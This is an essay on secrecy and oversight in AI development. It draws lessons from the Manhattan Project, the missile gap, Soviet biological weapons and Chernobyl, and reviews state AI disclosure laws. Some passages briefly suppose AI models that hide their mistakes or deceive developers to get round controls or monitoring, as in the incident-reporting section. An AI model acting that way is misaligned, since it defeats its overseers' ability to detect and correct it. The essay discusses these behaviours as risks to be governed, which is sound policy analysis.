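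Goudsmit's mission, called Alsos, followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for German nuclear research. Until then, according to The New York Review of Books, the Americans had only hints, such as reports that Germany was collecting heavy water. In November 1944 the team reached Strasbourg, where the university had several leading German physicists. The captured scientists would not talk, but Goudsmit found a large collection of papers, including correspondence with Heisenberg. He and a colleague started reading them in their tent after supper, according to HistoryNet. Groves later called the Strasbourg material "the most complete, dependable" evidence of its kind, as quoted in The Concord Review's *A German Bomb* (2023).

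Wellerstein thinks Groves was not fully convinced until the following spring. Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, says Groves changed his mind at the end of November or the beginning of December 1944. In a comment on Wellerstein's *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012), Norris adds that Groves tried to limit the spread of the news so that the scientists would keep working. If so, Groves was withholding evidence that the race was over from people who had joined because of it.

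### Joseph Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos early in 1944 with a group of scientists from Britain. He thought the only justification for an American bomb was to deter Germany from using one. *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985) was his first public explanation of why he had left.

Rotblat had begun to doubt the race before he saw any intelligence about Germany. The United States still had no bomb despite an enormous effort and industry undamaged by bombing, so he thought Germany was unlikely to finish one before it lost the war. In March 1944, he heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. He stayed in case Germany found a shortcut. Late that year, James Chadwick, the head of the British group, told him of an intelligence report that the Germans were not working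 on a bomb. "The whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be," Rotblat wrote, and he asked to leave.

Security officers responded with a thick file that accused Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that some of the conversations in it were invented, and the officers conceded that the file was worthless. Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos because the race was over, but the officers insisted that he tell nobody, including his colleagues, why he was going. They threatened to arrest him if he did, according to a New York Review of Books writer who had exchanged emails with him. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

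Rotblat warned readers that his account left out important personal matters. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (2025), his biographer, Andrew Brown, argues that he was partly pushed out. Groves was worried about French scientists on the project who wanted to visit a Communist colleague in Paris. Chadwick could simplify a dispute with the Americans by removing people who were not British, such as Rotblat, who had kept his Polish citizenship. Brown says Chadwick also wanted him back in Liverpool to rebuild nuclear physics there. Brown calls the departure "far more complicated" than Rotblat's version but "no less noble". *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that Rotblat's papers are inconsistent with parts of his account. The Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat* nevertheless accepts that he left for moral reasons as soon as he heard the news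 about Germany.

The news might not have made many others leave. By the end of 1944, scientists at Los Alamos seem to have realised that Germany was no longer the target, and they stayed. Rotblat thought most of them were content to let others decide how to use their work. Of those with scruples, some wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Physics Today also mentions inertia, since the scientists had already come so far.

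Earlier and wider disclosure might still have started the argument about using the bomb on Japan sooner. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime research, told President Roosevelt in June 1943 that the project's emphasis would shift if the target was Japan rather than Germany. Yet scientists in Chicago did not send their best-known objections to using the bomb on civilians until June 1945, two months before Hiroshima. Many of the scientists had agreed to help build a deterrent against a nuclear-armed Germany, and they had little time to object when it became a weapon for use against a country that had no nuclear weapons.

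### The missile gap

The United States was openly building long-range missiles in the late 1950s, but it kept much of its evidence about Soviet missiles secret. After the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957, American intelligence agencies produced a series of classified estimates of how many ICBMs the Soviets would build. The government has since released these estimates.

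| Date of the American estimate | Soviet ICBMs estimated or predicted |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | Possibly 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | By mid-1961, 150 according to the CIA, 200 according to the Air Force and 50 according to the Army and Navy |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers already in operation |
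| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers, with little increase expected in the coming months |

The true number in September 1961 was four. The earlier figures were mostly forecasts of what Soviet factories could produce, because analysts had few missiles to count. The Air Force, which had the most to gain from a large American missile force, gave the highest figure in 1960, but even the Army and Navy overestimated by a factor of more than ten.

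American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding a large missile deployment. President Eisenhower doubted the gap existed, but the planes had covered too little of the country to rule it out, and he didn't want to reveal the flights. John F. Kennedy was able to campaign on the missile gap in 1960 and win. Satellites began to return photographs in August 1960. A year later they had covered enough of the likely launch sites for analysts to abandon their forecasts. Reports from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, also suggested that the forecasts were too high.

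Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was an analyst at RAND, which did most of its work for the Air Force. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he wrote that he and his colleagues worked long hours to prevent a Soviet surprise attack that they thought might be close. He did not join RAND's pension scheme because he did not expect to live long enough to benefit. By his account, the general in charge of America's nuclear bombers and missiles still believed in August 1961 that the Soviet Union had 1,000 ICBMs.

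Ellsberg's top-secret clearance did not let him see the satellite photographs, which belonged to a separate compartment whose existence was also secret. RAND had helped develop the idea of spy satellites, but most of its strategists could not see what the satellites had found. When Ellsberg told his colleagues about the September estimate, they found it hard to believe because it undermined the assumption behind years of their work.

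He also came to think that access to secrets could make people worse at judging evidence. In 1968, he warned Henry Kissinger, who was about to become national security adviser, that people with high clearances soon stop learning from anyone who lacks them. They assume that an outsider would think differently if he knew what they know. His warning is a reason to doubt that staff can always rely on a leader who has seen the secret file.

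The government corrected the public record within weeks. In October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, announced in a speech that American nuclear forces were stronger than Soviet ones. He did not mention satellites, and the United States did not officially acknowledge its photographic satellites until 1978. Leaders can therefore sometimes publish a conclusion without revealing its source. But Khrushchev also learned from the speech that his bluff had failed, and some historians think this contributed to his decision to put missiles in Cuba the next year.

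Secrecy was only one cause of the mistaken belief in a missile gap. Even most American leaders did not know the true number of Soviet missiles until 1961, and Soviet boasts also misled them. For people like Ellsberg, the rules on access prolonged the mistake by only weeks or months. The American build-up continued even after leaders learned the true number.

### Soviet biological weapons after the 1972 convention

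Soviet biologists were told they were competing with an American biological weapons programme that no longer existed. The United States had run a large programme until President Nixon ended it in November 1969. In 1972, both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and possessing these weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its own programme. Much of the new work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes founded in the early 1970s that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation and eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

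Ken Alibek, who became second-in-command of the Soviet biological weapons programme, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that his superiors had told him the Americans were only pretending to have ended theirs. He believed them. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, draws on interviews with former members and also describes scientists who heard that the United States had a hidden programme. Some junior staff did not know they were working on weapons, because cover stories presented the work as vaccine or defence research.

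The Soviet leaders' beliefs are much less clear. They knew that they were breaking the convention themselves, and may naturally have assumed that the Americans were too. They also had a little evidence. In 1975, a Senate inquiry revealed that the CIA had violated Nixon's order to destroy toxin stocks by keeping several grams of shellfish toxin, though this was very far from a weapons programme.

American intelligence may have encouraged the mistake. For years, the FBI and the US Army used double agents to feed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical weapons. Raymond Garthoff, a former US diplomat and intelligence analyst, wrote in 2000 that the FBI had also passed on false reports of a secret American biological programme. If Soviet leaders believed these reports, the United States helped cause the weapons programme it had hoped the convention would prevent.

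The effect of these operations is disputed. The reports arrived around the time Soviet leaders were deciding what to do, and came through agents they had some reason to trust, which supports Garthoff's suggestion. But the Soviet programme dated from the 1920s, and its supporters had other reasons to expand it. Soviet genetics had fallen badly behind, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov saw military money as a way to catch up. Such arguments could have persuaded Soviet leaders without any American deception. The Soviet records that might settle the question are still closed.

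The secrecy harmed people long before the programme was exposed. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. The United States and Britain then pressed the Soviet government to allow laboratory visits, and in return the United States let Soviet officials visit American sites.

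Alibek joined the Soviet delegation to the United States in December 1991. He found former weapons buildings that had been abandoned or put to other uses, and concluded that there was no American programme. He resigned from Biopreparat soon afterwards and moved to the United States in 1992. His account closely resembles Rotblat's and needs the same caution. The Soviet Union was collapsing during his visit, so he had other reasons to leave, and specialists have questioned some of his claims about the programme. Neither man's story shows what most of his colleagues would have done with the same information.

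### False claims and claims that went out of date

The claims went wrong in different ways.

| | German atomic bomb | Soviet lead in missiles | Hidden American biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the rival programme exist? | Yes, as small-scale research | Yes | Not after 1969 |
| Was the claim ever reasonable? | Yes, until about 1942 | Yes, until better evidence arrived | Yes, while the real American programme lasted |
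| When did leaders have good evidence against it? | Between late 1943 and November 1944 | By September 1961 | Unknown |
| How did the best-known dissenter find out? | Rotblat's superior told him | Ellsberg heard about the new estimate | Alibek visited the American sites |

The claim of a missile gap was false from the start, since the Soviet Union had an ICBM programme but never the lead that Americans feared. The claim about biological weapons was also false for as long as Biopreparat existed, although older Soviet scientists could remember when it had been true. In the German case, the two sides were in similar positions until 1942. The claim of a close race then became false, but most of the people working on the American bomb did not learn this for at least two years.

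An outdated claim may be harder to correct than one that was always false, because the people who made it were right at the time. They have no lie to admit and can keep repeating the claim out of habit. By then, factories, budgets and careers also depend on the project. Nobody had told the scientists at Los Alamos what evidence would count as the end of the race, or promised to tell them when it arrived. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a government AGI project plan from the start for possibly abandoning the goal of building AGI quickly. Such a plan could naturally include a date for reviewing the race claim.

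The missile gap claim was corrected fastest, and clear evidence was probably not the only reason. Several agencies saw much of the same intelligence, and the Army and Navy had an interest in questioning the Air Force's figures because they competed with it for money. In the Manhattan Project, Groves was in charge of both the bomb and the intelligence about Germany. The Soviet scientists had nobody to ask outside the system that had made the claim. These three cases suggest, but are too few to prove, that access to evidence does more good when some of the people who have it would benefit from showing that the claim is wrong.

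### Programmes that faced a real rival

These cases cannot show how often race claims are false. Historians know about them because governments opened archives and scientists defected or wrote memoirs. The cases are remembered partly because the claims turned out to be wrong, and people whose leaders told them the truth about a rival have less reason to write about it.

Some secret programmes did face real rivals, so an engineer who treated every race claim as a deception would sometimes have been wrong. Soviet physicists who hurried to build an atomic bomb after 1945 knew that the United States already had one. When President Truman decided in 1950 to press ahead with the hydrogen bomb, American scientists feared that the Soviet Union might be working on one too, and it was.

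The selection could also work the other way, because a false claim is missing from the record if the government never admitted misleading its scientists about a rival. There may be more false claims than anyone knows about, or they may be far rarer relative to true ones than in these cases. An engineer who hears a race claim today can't use these three cases to estimate the odds that it is false, but they do show that able people with high clearances can believe a false claim for years.

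### How AI development differs

The AI race is easier to observe in several ways. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that most of it takes place in private companies, whereas states led the development of nuclear weapons and space exploration. Staff can move between companies and learn how far ahead their old employer really was, but physicists at Los Alamos could not join the German programme to compare its progress with their own.

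AI companies also sell their work, so an engineer who hears that a competitor has caught up can often try its latest released model the same day and compare it with her own company's. This is better evidence than anyone at Los Alamos had about the German programme before the Alsos mission, though it may be months out of date if the competitor is holding back a stronger model. Such comparisons are little help if the supposed rival is a secret state programme that sells nothing.

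A halt in publication can also reveal a secret programme. American physicists began to withhold papers on uranium fission in 1940, and two years later the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the subject had vanished from the journals. He inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. AI researchers still publish a great deal, so competitors would notice if a leading laboratory stopped publishing, even if they could not be sure why.

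Staff may also try Rotblat's method of judging a rival by the difficulty of their own work. It worked for him because a bomb required enormous factories that Germany would have struggled to build or hide. But the same reasoning misled the German scientists, who doubted that anyone else had built a bomb because they had failed to. When their British captors told them about Hiroshima in August 1945, Heisenberg suggested that "some dilettante in America" had been bluffing, according to the transcripts in Restricted Data's *What Did the Nazis Know About the Manhattan Project* (2013). This reasoning is even riskier in AI, where a better algorithm can replace a lot of computing power and a rival can copy a method that took its inventors years to find.

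## Oversight: what concealment removes and what limited disclosure restores

The German physicists had discussed nuclear weapons with one another for years and still believed something false about the Americans. A secret AI project could overlook a flaw in its own system in a similar way, because the people who check the system share the same information and many assumptions.

Secrecy makes flaws harder to find even when everyone is competent. Fewer people look for them, and most of those people work for the project, so a warning may delay their own work and embarrass their colleagues. Compartmentalisation can also keep evidence of a problem from the person who would recognise it. For example, a safety specialist may know that a training method tends to produce models that hide their mistakes, while another team is using that method and has orders not to tell her.

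Officials outside the project are even worse off. A regulator who knows that a model exists and has heard that it writes good code may still not think to ask whether the developer is using it to help train its successor.

### Twenty reviewers or two hundred

Suppose a system has one serious flaw, and each reviewer has a 5 per cent chance of finding it. If the reviewers work independently, the chance that all *n* of them miss it is 0.95ⁿ. For 20 reviewers, that is 36 per cent. For 200, it is about one in 28,500.

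This is the reasoning behind Kokotajlo's worry about leaving safety to a few dozen people, but it depends heavily on independence. Reviewers who trained at the same companies, read the same papers and run the same tests tend to overlook the same things. Suppose that one serious flaw in five is of a kind that nobody with a given background can see, and that each reviewer has a 6.25 per cent chance of finding any other flaw, so that the average is still 5 per cent. The chance that everyone misses the flaw is then

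0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9375ⁿ,

which never falls below 20 per cent, however many reviewers there are. The last column of the table divides the reviewers into two equal groups whose blind spots are unrelated.

| Number of reviewers | Chance that all miss it if they are independent | If they share one blind spot | If two groups have different blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 42% | 38% |
| 50 | 8% | 23% | 13% |
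| 100 | 0.6% | 20% | 5% |
| 200 | 0.004% | 20% | 4% |

Forty people drawn equally from two backgrounds would miss the flaw 18 per cent of the time, slightly less often than 200 people from one background. A secret project can hire more reviewers, but it may struggle to find people from different backgrounds because it has to choose those its leaders already trust. Running thousands of copies of an AI reviewer wouldn't help much either, since copies of one model miss the same flaws.

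Reviewers also have to report what they find. If 20 reviewers work for the project and each keeps quiet about half of the flaws they notice, the chance that its leaders never hear of this one rises from 36 to 60 per cent. Larger groups also produce more false alarms, which somebody has to investigate. If each reviewer has a 5 per cent chance of reporting a flaw that doesn't exist, 200 reviewers will raise ten false alarms on average.

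### The reactor flaw that the designers knew about

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power station pressed the emergency shutdown button during a test of the electricity supply. Within seconds, a power surge destroyed the reactor. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at first accepted the Soviet explanation, which put nearly all the blame on the operators. In the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), they shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design. The report includes a Soviet commission's account of what the designers had known before the accident.

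Control rods absorb neutrons, the particles that keep a nuclear chain reaction going, so lowering the rods into a reactor should slow the reaction. In the RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl, most of the rods had a length of graphite hanging below them. When an operator raised one of these rods all the way, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so when the rod started back down and the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the channel, the reaction there could briefly speed up.

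Other defects in the reactor made this one worse. The rods took 18 seconds to go in fully. In some conditions, extra steam in the cooling water sped up the reaction, which then boiled more water. Soviet engineers had found signs of all these problems before 1986.

| Date | What engineers found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| November 1975 | The reactor's design contributed to an accident at the Leningrad plant | Officials blamed a manufacturing defect and did not tell those running other RBMK plants the real causes |
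| May 1976 | A leading nuclear institute said the reactors needed a faster emergency shutdown system | Engineers developed and installed one only after the Chernobyl accident |
| 1980 | A design institute listed conditions that made the reactor less stable, including having few rods inserted | The designers did not explain the danger to operating staff |
| Late 1983 | Tests at the Ignalina plant, and at the Chernobyl reactor that later exploded, showed that lowering the rods could speed up the reaction | The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes, but did not make them |

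Secrecy explains the first row better than the last. The 1983 finding reached other plants, but engineers widely assumed that the dangerous conditions would never occur, and the matter seems to have been forgotten. *Reasons and scale of the accident*, on the Chornobyl plant's own website, likewise describes planned upgrades that engineers carried out slowly or not at all.

The operators did have a rule that would have helped, which was to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core. The limit dated from the Leningrad accident. But staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought its purpose was to help them spread power evenly through the core, according to Nuclear Engineering International. They did not know that breaking it could make the reactor unstable. The instrument that calculated the figure was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to update it.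 A calculation made after the Chernobyl accident found that the core had held the equivalent of eight rods just before the test. People are more likely to break a safety rule if they think it is only there for convenience.

Soviet regulations also let the plant's managers run the test without consulting the reactor's designers or the regulator, so no one who understood the rods had to approve it.

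The IAEA advisers concluded that an independent review would surely have exposed the design's deficiencies. That is probably right, but the designers already knew about most of them, so a reviewer would have been more useful for insisting on repairs. The Soviet regulator was too weak to do this, and officials had approved the design even though it broke many of the country's safety rules.

Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, mocked the idea that explaining the danger to operators would have been enough. In his reply to the advisers in Nuclear Engineering International, he argued that nobody should run a reactor that can explode in conditions its operators cannot avoid. A Soviet court had sent him to prison for the accident, so he had an interest in blaming the design, but his point is sound. Telling staff about a flaw helps most when they can fix it or refuse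 to work with it.

The aftermath of the accident is the best evidence for outside review. Soviet experts did not mention the flaw in the rods when they presented their account in Vienna in August 1986. The agency's advisers found the account plausible and did not look for another explanation. Other analysts then used the data released at the meeting to model the accident. Some could not reproduce the surge from the steam effect alone and proposed the rods as a further cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect the next year.

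These analysts had an advantage over reviewers of a working system because they knew something had gone badly wrong. Still, foreigners with incomplete data found a flaw that the reactor's owners had left out of their account, and that advisers who relied on that account missed. Outside reviewers of an AI model would likewise need its test data as well as the developer's conclusions.

### A secret calculation that was right

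Small secret groups sometimes catch their own mistakes. At a meeting on bomb design in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If each fusion released enough energy to cause more, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, another physicist at the meeting, soon found mistakes in Teller's assumptions and concluded that this would not happen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a fuller argument in a secret Los Alamos report in 1946, a year after the first test.

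They compared the rate at which very hot air gains energy from fusion with the rate at which it loses energy through radiation, because the reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. They assumed that nitrogen fused much more readily than they thought likely, and still found that the losses were greater at every temperature. The margin was smallest at a temperature that no bomb then under consideration could produce in air, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. They nevertheless recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

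The question suited a small group because it was narrow, the physicists could allow for what they didn't know by making pessimistic assumptions, and several of the world's best experts were already on the project. If five reviewers each have an 80 per cent chance of finding an error, all five will miss it only 0.03 per cent of the time, so hundreds more would add little.

One success doesn't show that such groups are reliable, especially since nobody would have survived to record a failure. In 1954, American weapon designers assumed that one form of lithium in a new hydrogen bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion. The bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as they predicted, and its fallout harmed Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

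In this respect, an advanced AI model is more like the reactor than the nitrogen calculation. Its behaviour comes from training, and no one can yet put a reliable upper limit on what it might do by comparing a few known rates.

### Rules that wait for a release

Many safety rules apply when a product reaches the public. Regulators crash-test cars and require trials of new drugs because the main danger is to the people who use them. METR argues that this approach suits AI only if most of the risk comes from customers. It does not suit a model that can cause harm inside the company that built it.

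A rule that requires tests before public release does not cover models that a company uses only internally, and even a test before internal use might come too late to prevent theft. The company can end internal misuse by switching the model off, but thieves can still steal the weights. METR therefore recommends that developers forecast a model's capabilities and secure their systems before they train it.

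The internal version of a model may also be more dangerous than the one customers get. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) notes that the internal version may have different safeguards and permissions, and that companies could plausibly use it with incomplete safeguards and little scrutiny. It adds that there is no public evidence either way, which makes it hard to know what a rule should require.

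Rules in other industries sometimes apply before a product goes on sale. Stix and colleagues found recurring requirements in the rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and new pesticides to assess risks, limit access inside an organisation and share critical safety information with selected people. They also examined more than 20 enacted or proposed AI laws in the United States and the European Union. In most of them, a regulator could interpret "deploy" as covering more than public or commercial release. But a company could dispute that interpretation, and a regulator could only apply it to an internal model it knew about.

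### What developers must tell officials

California addressed the problem in SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter one the year before, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a developer doesn't have to publish a report on a new model until it releases the model. But large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

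| Rules | What officials learn about internal systems | How often | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same kind of summary, and a statement of who owns the developer | Summaries every three months, or on a schedule agreed with the state | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
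| Illinois's SB 315 | Duties closely modelled on the other two laws, with yearly outside audits | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Most provisions take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | A report on the risks and safeguards of each model going on the market | By the time the model goes on the market | Voluntary, published in July 2025 |

The Californian summary covers risk assessments, so a developer could send an accurate one without listing every internal model or explaining what each can do. A model that went into use just after one summary might also work for three months before the next. At the pace METR measured at Anthropic in 2026, those three months would equal about six months of progress at the old rate.

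Only officials with a specific need to know may read the summaries, and the public has no right to request them. The Office of Emergency Services may pass reports of serious incidents to legislators, the Governor and the federal government, but the law gives it no similar permission for the summaries. The law also gives the office no power to order further tests or delay a project. The Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to report or breaks its own published safety framework, but the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of the $500 million annual revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

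The revenue threshold creates another gap. A well-funded laboratory that sold nothing, and had no affiliates that did, would not have to give California a summary, however capable its models were. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A laboratory running a secret sprint under a federal contract might therefore have little to report to the state.

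SB 53 became weaker as it passed through the legislature. Amendments moved assessments of internal use from public disclosure to confidential summaries and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. An earlier version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Keeping the summaries confidential is defensible, because publishing them might help rivals or thieves. Dropping the audits is harder to justify, since officials have no other regular way to find out whether a summary is complete.

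New York's law gives officials more power. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Fines start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for repeated violations, and large developers pay for the office that oversees them. The department has regulated companies' cybersecurity for almost a decade, which should help it ask about stolen weights but may help less with questions about AI that automates research.

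Illinois restored the audits that California had dropped. Its law otherwise follows the same template as the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026. The law takes effect in two stages (Wilson Sonsini, 2026), and audits are not required until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

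Under the EU's AI Act, officials directly receive information similar to the safety frameworks that California makes large developers publish, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes. Companies can voluntarily follow the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act, and the European Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules on these models were due to begin in August 2026. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the market. Its preamble excludes a model used purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that does AI research might or might not be excluded, because its work eventually goes into products.

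California's and New York's laws might not last. A presidential order told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws the agencies considered too burdensome, and in April 2026 the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought these two could be prime targets. If the courts struck them down and Congress didn't replace them, American officials would again depend on what companies chose to tell them about internal models.

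### Incidents that officials may never hear about

The state laws also require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the definition is narrow. Under the California Legislature's wording, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A developer would therefore not have to report the theft of a very dangerous model under this rule until somebody got hurt. An incident also counts, even if nobody is hurt, when a model outside a test deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

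New York's RAISE Act originally covered more incidents. The National Law Review lists the theft or escape of weights, failures of important controls and unauthorised use among those in the earlier version. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that such an event had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but the harm did not have to occur. Amendments in March 2026 replaced this definition with California's, but New York kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Both states require a warning within 24 hours when lives are in immediate danger.

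Chernobyl suggests that the earlier definition was better. The Leningrad accident and the 1983 tests were warnings that officials could have acted on before the disaster. A law that mostly counts injuries leaves out similar warnings about AI, and officials can't act on warnings they never receive. A broader definition would also bring them more reports of minor events, but they can learn to sort those.

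The people at risk may also be in another country. In 2026, OpenAI delayed telling Australia about a breach of a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. None of the American state laws would have guaranteed Australia a prompt warning. A breach that injured nobody would usually fall outside California's definition of a reportable incident. Even if it qualified, the company would report it to a Californian office, and the law doesn't list foreign governments among those the office may inform.

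A late warning is especially harmful in such a case because the owner of a breached system can often do more than anyone else to limit the damage. Australian officials could close the weakness, check whether anyone had taken or changed records, and warn patients only once they knew about the breach. A company may reasonably want a few days to establish the facts, but it could still send a short first warning and correct it later, as the state laws already allow for incident reports.

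### Telling people enough without publishing the technology

Developers can tell outsiders a lot about a model without giving them the means to build it. The main options for disclosure differ in who learns what and whether they can act on it.

| Form of disclosure | Who learns what | What could leak | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability report | Officials learn what the model can do | How far ahead or behind the developer is | Officials, and people responsible for defences |
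| Safety case | Reviewers learn why the developer thinks the model is safe enough | Weak points in the safeguards | The developer, or a regulator with power to reject the case |
| Embedded evaluator | A few outsiders see internal data, and the public sees what they may publish | Research methods and unreleased results | The developer at first, and others after publication |
| Auditor under the White House Accord | The auditor and the board learn whether the company's controls work | Details of security and internal controls | The board |

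A capability report is the simplest form of limited disclosure. It might tell officials that a model can finish most research tasks with occasional help, without explaining how the developer trained it. Publishing the report could make a race between closely matched rivals more dangerous, but sharing it confidentially avoids most of that problem. METR compares this approach to how security researchers handle a newly discovered software flaw, which they don't immediately announce publicly.

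Reports would be more useful if every developer had to answer the same questions on a fixed date. Each would have to say whether it has a model more capable than any it has released, when that model finished training, and how much of the company's research the model does. Officials would then not have to suspect a project exists before asking about it. A developer that hid one would have to give a false answer, which is easier to punish than silence.

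A safety case gives reviewers an argument they can challenge. For example, a developer might argue that its model cannot do serious damage because it lacks certain skills and because staff would notice an attempt in time. A reviewer can then ask for the evidence behind each claim. Stix and colleagues recommend a similar document describing a system's capabilities, tests and safeguards, which cleared staff and government agencies would see before internal use begins.

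Soviet rules required the Chernobyl reactor's designers to show that its emergency system would work in any emergency conditions, which is part of a safety case. They never did, because their analysis ignored effects that could speed up the reaction, but officials approved the reactor anyway. An AI company could likewise write a weak safety case and approve it itself. A safety case is most useful when someone outside the project can refuse permission to continue.

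Embedded evaluators learn more than they would from a report because they can ask follow-up questions. METR, for example, used its access to Anthropic's data to correct the impression left by the company's own risk report. A regulator with only that report would probably have been misled too.

An evaluator who depends on the company's invitation may hesitate to criticise it, or may come to share its staff's assumptions after months of working beside them. Rotating evaluators from different organisations would reduce both problems and add reviewers with different blind spots. A regulator could also choose the evaluators and set the terms of their access. Even then, evaluators can only warn unless the law or a contract gives someone the authority to stop the work.

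The White House Accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so the board may be the only body able to act on an audit that finds problems. Boards can replace executives, but they also answer to investors who may want the company to go faster.

Illinois will require audits by law. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says the auditor must meet specific independence criteria and check each year whether the developer has complied with the state's law. This could catch a company that ignores its own safety framework. It is less likely to catch one that follows a poor framework, since following a framework doesn't show that it is good enough.

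### Whether more access weakens security

Anyone who learns a secret might leak it, so adding reviewers raises the chance of a leak by the same arithmetic that supports adding them. Suppose each person with access has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a serious leak in a year. With 20 people, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent, and with 200 it is 63 per cent. Giving hundreds of outsiders full access to a project's most dangerous model would be a serious mistake.

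Adding a few well-chosen outsiders is easier to defend. In the earlier example, 20 insiders with the same blind spot missed a flaw 42 per cent of the time. Adding 20 reviewers with a different background cut this to 18 per cent, but raised the chance of a leak from about 10 to 18 per cent. If there is an even chance that the model has such a flaw, the extra reviewers reduce the risk of an undetected flaw by 12 percentage points and increase the risk of a leak by about 9. Adding them is worthwhile unless a leak would be at least 1.4 times as harmful as an undetected flaw. These numbers are invented, but a developer could make the same comparison with its own estimates.

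A stolen capability report is far less useful to a thief than stolen weights, but the comparison treats all leaks as equally bad. Most officials don't need to see the weights. Reviewers who need to run the model can do so on the company's own secured computers, and only a few of them need to see how it works. This tiered access can keep most outsiders away from the most damaging secrets.

A government office that collected reports from every leading developer would still be a tempting target for spies. California's restrictions on who may read the summaries are a sensible precaution, and officials could also store each company's reports separately. Some information, such as the weak points in a company's security, might be too dangerous to send, so officials could read it at the company instead.

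A developer that cites security as a reason for secrecy should say which information would help a thief and who should not see it. Security is a weak reason for withholding safety results from the company's own staff, because many of them already have access to more valuable secrets, such as code and training methods. Seeing the safety results would add little to what they could leak.

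## Leaving, refusing and speaking out from inside a secret project

An employee who reads a worrying safety result can raise it with her managers, refuse to do some of the work, or resign. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman divided people's responses to a failing organisation into exit (leaving) and voice (objecting in the hope of changing it). He thought the two could support each other, because managers take complaints more seriously from people who might leave. Refusing a task while keeping the job is partly exit and partly voice.

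### What a dissenter needs

Secrecy can get in the way of exit and voice at four points.

| What the dissenter needs | To leave | To object | What can take it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| To know what the project does | Yes | Yes | Compartmentation, and secrecy of capability |
| To know if the reason for the project has lapsed | Yes, if that reason keeps her there | Yes, if she objects on that ground | Compartmented race information |
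| An audience allowed to hear her | No | Yes | Secrecy of existence, classification and confidentiality terms |
| A cost she can bear | Yes | Yes | Threats to her shares, clearance, visa or liberty |

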